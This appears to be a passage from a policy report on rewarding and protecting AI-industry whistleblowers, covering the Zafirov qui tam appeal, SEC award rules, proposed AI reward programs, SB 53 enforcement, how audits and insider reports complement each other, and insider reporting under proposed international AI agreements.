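On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed Mizelle's decision in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* on September 1, 2026. The judges held that an officer must occupy a continuing position, and that Zafirov did not. According to National Law Review's *Zafirov Update*, they reasoned that her role would end with the case, that she would receive a share of the money only if she won, and that nobody could take over her role if she gave it up. They did not decide whether she was exercising the kind of power that belongs to an officer.

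They also left two other arguments for Mizelle's court to decide, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes. One relies on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the other on the Take Care Clause, which makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Both arguments are that a private person who sues for the government takes over part of the president's job. The government's power to end a suit like Jackson's is a fairly good answer, because the president's lawyers can, with a court's approval, stop any case they seriously object to.

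The Supreme Court may have to decide whether qui tam suits are constitutional. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against them, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the court should consider the question in an appropriate case. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) describes the disputes in other appeals courts. The Third Circuit heard the same arguments in March 2026, in an appeal against a $1.64 billion award, but has since sent the two sides to a mediator. Two Fifth Circuit judges have expressed doubts about the law. In January the Sixth Circuit declined to reopen the question.

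Another appeal raising the remaining arguments is pending in the Fifth Circuit, and the Justice Department has intervened to defend the law, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. For now, an AI company employee can still file a qui tam suit anywhere in the country. If the challengers won, the government could still sue contractors itself but would lose the private plaintiffs who bring it many of its cases.

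### Tips to the SEC

When someone sends a tip to the SEC, the agency investigates, decides whether to bring a case and runs it, so the tipster does not sue anyone. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the rules for rewards. The tipster must volunteer original information, meaning information from her own knowledge or analysis, before the agency asks her for it. If her information leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, she receives between 10% and 30% of everything the agency collects, not just of the part above $1 million. If several people qualify, they share that award.

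Suppose an AI developer tells investors that an outside team has tested all its models, when the team has tested only half. An employee reports this to the SEC, which collects $10 million. Her reward would be between $1 million and $3 million. It would probably be $3 million, because the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the maximum if it expects that amount to be no more than $5 million and nothing she did counts against her. She would get nothing if the sanction were $900,000.

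She would also get nothing if the company never paid. In a 2025 case, a whistleblower helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any by the time it issued its final order.

The false statement has to matter to investors. A false claim about biological testing could qualify if a scandal or a ban would badly damage the company. A developer can mislead its investors even if it is not listed on a stock exchange. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who had reported a company for misleading investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). A developer that exaggerated its safety team's work might be doing something similar, though investors usually care more about a unit's profits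 than about its safety work.

In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The year before, it awarded $60 million to 48 people. The 2026 total was still well below the $600 million for 2023 and $255 million for 2024 that Sadoudi (2026) reports in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

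An employee deciding whether to risk her career cannot count on a large award, because a few people get most of the money. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* reports that three people received nearly 90% of the first $88 million awarded in fiscal year 2026, while 14 received less than $500,000 each.

Future rewards may be smaller still, because they are a percentage of the money the SEC obtains in its cases. It obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2026, down from an adjusted $2.7 billion the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency describes the change as a retooling and not a retreat. Someone who sends a tip gets no reward if the agency does not bring a case.

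### Dangers that earn nothing

Both laws offer rewards for reporting particular kinds of deception. The table shows how they apply to four things an employee might discover at an AI company.

| What the employee knows | Qui tam suit | SEC reward |
|---|---|---|
| The company lied about safety testing to win a federal contract | Possible, if the government lost money | Only if the lie also misled investors |
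| The company lied about safety testing to investors | Only if the lie also cost the government money | Possible, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| The company published a false transparency report that affected neither investors nor federal spending | No | No |
| The company told the truth about a dangerous model and released it lawfully | No | No |

California's SB 53 forbids false transparency reports but does not offer rewards to people who expose them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not offer rewards either, so an employee who suffered no retaliation could not collect money under either one.

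*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes an AI reward program in which a central office would receive and investigate tips and pay people a percentage of any sanction that resulted. Beri and Baker would start from the SEC's range of 10% to 30% but go higher unless sanctions were very large, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers in a small industry where people know one another. The reward should always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the penalty and split the profit.

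The size of the sanctions would matter more than the percentage. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, which is little compared with the $2 million in unvested equity a researcher might lose. If California copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a single violation would never earn a reward. The EU does not pay rewards from its fines, but it can fine a company with €5 billion in turnover up to €150 million over a general-purpose model, and 10% to 30% of that would be €15 million to €45 million.

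A whistleblower who reports a lawful danger also cannot receive a share of a sanction, because there is no sanction. Lawmakers would need to pay her from a fund and decide how much a warning is worth. The SEC already pays its rewards from a fund, which held about $319 million in September 2025 and comes entirely from money that violators have paid. An AI office could set up a similar fund and pay fixed sums for warnings about dangers that broke no law. But somebody would have to judge whether each danger was real, which is often harder than finding out whether a company lied, so the office might end up paying for alarming guesses.

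Beri and Baker advise starting gradually. They worry that companies could use a very generous program to argue against accepting audits. They also suggest that auditors might not need the full reward, because finding problems is already their job. They would offer S visas, which the United States gives to informants, to people abroad who know about violations such as AI chip smuggling.

### What a public right to sue would need

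A legislature could instead let members of the public sue over false safety disclosures, a power SB 53 leaves to California's Attorney General. If it allowed only people who had lost money to sue, hardly anyone would qualify, because readers seldom lose money over a false sentence in a transparency report. Setting a fixed sum for each violation would let people sue in a state's own courts without showing a financial loss. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury, and an ordinary reader of the report probably could not.

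The law could also copy the qui tam suit by letting a private person sue for the state's civil penalty and keep a share. The state would not need to have lost money, because the penalty would be for the false statement. The arguments in Zafirov's case would not apply to such a suit in state court, because they concern the president's powers rather than a governor's.

An outsider would still have trouble starting a case, because she could see the published report but not the test records, and a court might dismiss her complaint before she could demand them. An employee with the records could bring a much stronger case. A period under seal would let the Attorney General look at the evidence first, take over a good case and ask the court to end a bad one. It would also keep dangerous technical details out of public files while officials decided what to remove.

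A right to sue would give developers another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, because any member of the public could sue over a precise promise. Lawmakers who want to allow such suits would therefore also have to require precise promises.

### Do rewards bring out better information?

To find out what makes people report wrongdoing, Beri and Baker collected 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work.

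At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) seemed to have a moral motive, and at least ten seemed to have a grudge. Only eight (27%) seemed to have any financial motive, and for some of them it was a payoff they might expect from their own employer. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

Most of these people had no reward to seek, so this does not show that rewards are useless. By Beri and Baker's count, only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Their data are more informative about the harm that came from reporting. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. (The ranges allow for cases where the sources were inconclusive.) At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.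 A reward could help make up for the harm, but it could ease that doubt only if the office offering it had a record of acting on tips.

The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who succeeded in drawing attention to wrongdoing, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who kept quiet or were ignored. It is also small and overrepresents famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. Motives are hard to judge from the outside, because a whistleblower has good reason to tell a reporter that she acted on principle. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, but could not eliminate the problem.

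In a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies and filed qui tam suits, the participants could hope for a share of the money recovered, yet they gave integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The study relied on self-reports, but it suggests that people can care about both the money and the wrongdoing.

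Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of money, because researchers can offer a reward to some people and not others. A 2023 review of such experiments, which Beri and Baker discuss, found that rewards make people more likely to report. The results are mixed on whether money also weakens, or "crowds out", the moral motive. But participants don't risk their careers, so the findings may not carry over to an AI researcher with millions of dollars in equity.

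In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that people filed more suits under the False Claims Act where the financial incentives were stronger, and that the government joined a larger share of those suits. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee studied the SEC's whistleblower program by comparing companies that already faced the risk of reward-seeking whistleblowers under state laws with companies that did not. After Congress created the program, accounting fraud fell more among the companies for which the risk was new, which suggests that the prospect of a paid informant deterred some of them from cheating.

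Those findings are the best reason to expect rewards would work in AI, but both studies are about money. An accountant can usually tell whether a company has booked a sale that never happened, but a safety evaluator may have to argue about whether a test was hard enough. The agency that receives her report may also have nobody who can tell whether she is right.

### Weak claims, skipped channels and leaks

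Companies object that rewards attract people with bad information, and the SEC does get a lot of it. In fiscal year 2025 it received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, and it denied award claims from 275 people. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year. The SEC may receive more tips, since whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of them (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

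Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If an office often punished innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it would no longer protect them. A false tip that an official discards in five minutes does little harm. Dey and colleagues' result is also reassuring, because the government joined a larger share of suits when incentives were stronger. If the stronger incentives had mostly attracted worthless suits, that share should have fallen.

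A reward program also needs staff to read the tips. Critics of the SEC's program say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands a year. An AI office would get fewer tips, but it would need people who understand biological tests and model security, and AI companies pay such people very well. If a small office took a year to answer, people with good information would soon stop sending it tips.

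A bad qui tam suit does more damage than a bad tip, because the person who files it can go ahead without the government and make the company pay for lawyers. That is a reason to begin with tips in AI, where courts and lawyers have little experience with safety claims. But tips, unlike suits, can succeed only if officials are willing to act.

Employers also fear that staff will go straight to the government without giving them a chance to fix the problem. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report inside the organization, and at least 83% made their last one outside it. At least ten of the 15 who began inside therefore went outside later. But few of the whistleblowers could have earned a reward, so the sample doesn't show whether a large reward would lead more employees to skip the internal report.

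The SEC's rules encourage employees to report internally, but also to go to the SEC quickly. An employee who uses her company's internal channel may get a higher percentage, and one who interferes with it may get a lower one, though the agency did not reduce any award for this in fiscal year 2025. It did reduce eight awards because people had waited too long to report, and it often considers who came forward first when it divides an award. Dodd-Frank also protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the agency. A careful employee would therefore tell her manager and the SEC on the same day. A reward program for AI whistleblowers could ease the pressure to report externally right away by treating the date of an employee's internal report as the date of her tip, as long as she went to the government within a few months.

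None of these studies measured leaks of technical secrets, which may be the most serious worry in AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could check one another's compliance with AI rules without exposing their models or code. Their six methods include whistleblower programs, but only ones that are not public and accept a narrow range of reports. They think such programs would be fairly simple to set up, but that it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

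A reward can help keep secrets if it is available only to people who use the official channel. The SEC pays only people who submit their information to it, so an employee with a valuable secret has a financial reason to take it there. A qui tam suit puts secrets at greater risk, because a court normally unseals the complaint once the government has decided whether to join, as happened with Jackson's. An AI office would also hold secrets from every developer whose staff had written to it. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities, and the developers' secrets would need the same protection. An employee may not need to send those secrets at all. To show that her company stopped a biological test early, for example, she could send the dates and the log of completed questions without the model's answers.

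## How audits and insider reports check each other

An official who receives that log of completed questions still has to find out whether it is genuine. An assessor with access to the company could compare it with the company's own records and ask the testers why they stopped. The employee can also help the assessor by revealing that a record exists. The company often chooses what assessors see, so an insider may be the only person who can tell them that the records are incomplete.

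Published claims make it easier for employees to report problems and for assessors to check them. If a company writes that it finished a biological test, an employee who thinks the testing was inadequate can contradict a definite statement. If the company had said nothing, she could offer only an opinion. Because SB 53 bans false statements, she is also reporting a violation of law, which California's general whistleblower statute protects. The assessor can check whether the company finished the test, a question with a yes-or-no answer.

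### From a false claim to a penalty

Imagine that a large developer in California publishes a transparency report saying it completed a 200-question virology test on its new model. The testers actually stopped after 90 questions to meet the release date, and an engineer has seen the log. The company will pay a penalty only if all of the following happens:

1. The company makes a definite claim that the law covers. If it had written that it tested the model "as appropriate," the engineer would have little to contradict. The model must also be above SB 53's computing threshold.
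2. Someone who knows the truth reads the claim. The testers may never see the final report, and its writers may not know that the test stopped early.
3. That person tells someone the law recognizes. The engineer may stay silent for fear of losing her equity or her visa. A self-employed tester would have no protection in California at all.
4. The Attorney General's staff take the report seriously. They have to understand why 110 missing questions matter.
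5. Someone checks the evidence. An assessor could do this quickly, but only if the company has agreed to let the assessor examine the test. Otherwise the state has to obtain the records itself, if the developer has kept them.
6. The Attorney General proves that the statement was materially false or misleading. The company might argue that 90 questions were enough to make the result reliable, or that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.
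7. The penalty is large enough to matter. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the state might settle for less.

Even if each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all of them would succeed only about 21% of the time. If an assessor confirms the engineer's account, officials can more easily believe it and prove the case.

However, California law does little to connect the engineer with the assessor. Neither SB 53 nor the general statute lists outside assessors among those she can safely report to, and an auditor who finds the missing questions first has no duty to tell the state. Legislators could fix much of this by protecting reports to state-designated auditors and requiring those auditors to pass on evidence of a false statement.

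### Who uncovers wrongdoing elsewhere

The best evidence on who usually exposes false AI safety claims comes from corporate fraud, because there are too few proven AI cases to show a pattern. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They removed weak claims, foreign companies and companies with less than $750 million in assets, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then searched the news, finding about 800 articles per case, to identify who first exposed each fraud.

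Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13%. No group exposed close to half of the frauds, which is a good reason not to rely on one kind of check.

Auditors' share of the frauds exposed rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's new protections for employees had any effect. But their data covered only a short period after the law passed, and a rise in one group's share lowers the others'. Money seemed to matter more to employees than these protections did. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where qui tam rewards are more often available, and 14% in other industries.

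Employees and auditors both suffered professionally for speaking up. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not, and AI assessors describe the same pressure.

The companies in the study settled, so no court established that they had committed fraud. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who received the credit, which would make the 17% figure too low.

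*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is a larger and more recent survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members described 2,402 cases from 143 countries that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and external audits about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they were the source in roughly a quarter of all cases.

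The 2% figure makes external audits look worse than they probably are. In 90% of the cases, which involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets, the median loss was $104,000. An outside auditor who checks whether a large company's accounts are broadly accurate could easily miss a theft of that size. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, which are more like a false safety report. The 10% that Dyck and colleagues found for auditors is therefore a better, though still rough, guide. Neither study counts frauds that people didn't commit because they expected an audit.

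Most employees who report a problem start inside the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from a firm that runs reporting systems. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

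*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft, reports that companies whose use of their systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Managers may have learned about problems in time to fix them. It could also be that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

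An assessor should be careful about treating a lack of internal reports at an AI company as good news, because employees may not trust the reporting channel. Even a large number of reports may not reveal much about safety. Sarbanes-Oxley required public companies to have internal reporting systems for accounting complaints, but only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment. The assessor needs to know how many reports were about model safety and what the company did about them.

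These figures may carry over poorly to AI. Financial fraud often has victims who notice it, and customers, suppliers and competitors provided about a third of the tips in the ACFE survey. An AI developer's customers cannot see that it never finished a biological test. Employees may therefore provide a larger share of the useful tips in AI, but more false claims may go undiscovered. Accountants also have established rules for deciding whether a sale is genuine, while safety researchers still disagree about what makes a test adequate. On the other hand, an auditor hired specifically to check a safety claim could do much better than 2%.

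### How much the two checks add to each other

Audits and insider reports are more likely to expose a false safety claim together than either is alone. Suppose 20 employees know that a claim is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one report is 33%. If an audit also has a 30% chance of catching the false claim, whether or not anyone reports it, the chance that both checks fail is 0.67 × 0.70, or 47%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 53%. These percentages are invented, but the chance of a report generally rises with the number of people who know and their willingness to speak.

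| Employees who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report | Chance of a report or an audit finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 37% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 46% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 53% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 75% |

The audit adds most when few people know or most of them are afraid to report. With 20 employees, raising each one's chance of reporting from 2% to 5% brings the combined chance of detection to 75%, about the same as the 73% from doubling the audit's success rate. Better legal protection might achieve the same improvement more cheaply, though nobody knows how much it would change employees' behavior.

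The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is doubtful. They work for the same managers, hold equity in the same company and see what happens to anyone who speaks up. Suppose that at nine companies out of ten nobody would report, while at the tenth each employee has a 20% chance of doing so. The average chance per employee is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report from 20 employees at a randomly chosen company falls from 33% to about 10%. Employees may also wait for someone else to go first, or one report may encourage several more.

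Audits and employee reports are not independent either. A company that hides records from its auditor may also frighten its staff, so both checks could fail at the same company. The combined chance would stay at 33% if the audit caught only faults that employees would have reported anyway, and would rise to 63% if it caught only faults they would not have reported. Audits could bring the chance closer to 63% by concentrating on parts of the company where few people know what is happening. Private interviews could also make employees more willing to speak, and their answers could show the auditor where to look.

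The same arithmetic applies to mistaken reports. If each of 20 employees at an honest company had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a false claim, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18%. An assessor with access to the test log might settle the matter in a day. This protects the company and makes officials less likely to dismiss the next report because the last one was wrong.

### Protection for the assessors' own staff

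An assessor's employee may be the first outsider to discover that a developer has published a false claim. Gitau and colleagues point out that she might find the developer had reported its results selectively, misled a regulator or designed a test in a way that predictably understated a model's abilities. But she works for the assessor, often under a partnership in which the developer pays nothing. SB 53 does not protect her from the developer, and as Gitau and colleagues read it, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not either.

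The developer cannot dismiss someone who works for an outside assessor, but it could bar her from its offices, end the assessor's access or refuse to hire her later. Her own managers might want her to keep quiet, because they need the developer's goodwill. The federal bill would probably protect her from retaliation by the assessor, since it is her employer, but that would not help if the developer shut the assessor out.

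Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to any person who has received a non-public AI system, or related safety information, from a developer under a written agreement. "Person" would include organizations, so METR itself could bring a claim. The ban on retaliation would cover any company whose written contract lets it influence the person's work, even if it does not pay for that work. A person covered this way could go directly to federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department did not suit their case.

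They cite a law that protects employees of federal contractors and grantees, and the history of Sarbanes-Oxley. By 2010, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress then added subsidiaries to the law, and in *Lawson* the Supreme Court extended its protection to contractors' employees. These are good precedents for protecting people who work one step away from the company they report, but they do not fully solve the assessors' problem. The *Lawson* plaintiffs were suing their own employers, while an assessor's researcher mainly needs protection from a company that does not employ her.

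The remedies would need to change too. METR usually takes no fee, so doubling its lost pay would give it nothing. A court order restoring its access until it finished the assessment would help it more. Congress might also need to narrow the proposed definition, which could cover any customer who tries an unreleased model under a written agreement. A developer could still replace an incompetent assessor if it met the bill's burden of proof.

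### Interviews and insiders in international agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have a similar problem, because they could not easily see inside one another's laboratories. Baker and colleagues propose checking compliance partly by monitoring AI chips and partly through the people who work with them. Developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, a report would be almost certain.

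Employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so they would have a specific claim to contradict even if the public never saw it. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence those employees. In interviews, employees might reveal a violation unintentionally, because people who have agreed to lie may struggle to keep their stories consistent. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would help protect technical secrets.

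If an interview or a tip suggested a violation but did not prove it, inspectors could ask for an explanation and then examine the facility or team involved more closely. Insider reports would also make it riskier to forge financial records or tamper with monitoring equipment, because more people would have to keep the secret.

A state could try to prevent insider reports by involving only a small group of people whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. It may also need fewer people as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could have someone remove that training, but that person would then know about the violation and could report it.

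Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and offer a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs and some AI research. Both countries would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. A researcher's home government could oversee her interview, ostensibly to prevent misconduct, but its presence could easily stop her from speaking freely.

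The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and cancel any contract that restricted their reports. Member states would also offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues added these terms because the international system of nuclear inspections has no explicit protection for informants whose own governments retaliate against them. They also considered rewards, but warned that governments might see these as paying citizens to betray their country.

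Credible information from an insider could lead to a *challenge inspection*, in which the suspected country would have to open a site within 24 hours. But the inspection would first need consensus approval from the treaty's executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratory, however good the whistleblower's evidence was. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence or turn to the draft's harsher measures, which range from sanctions to military strikes.
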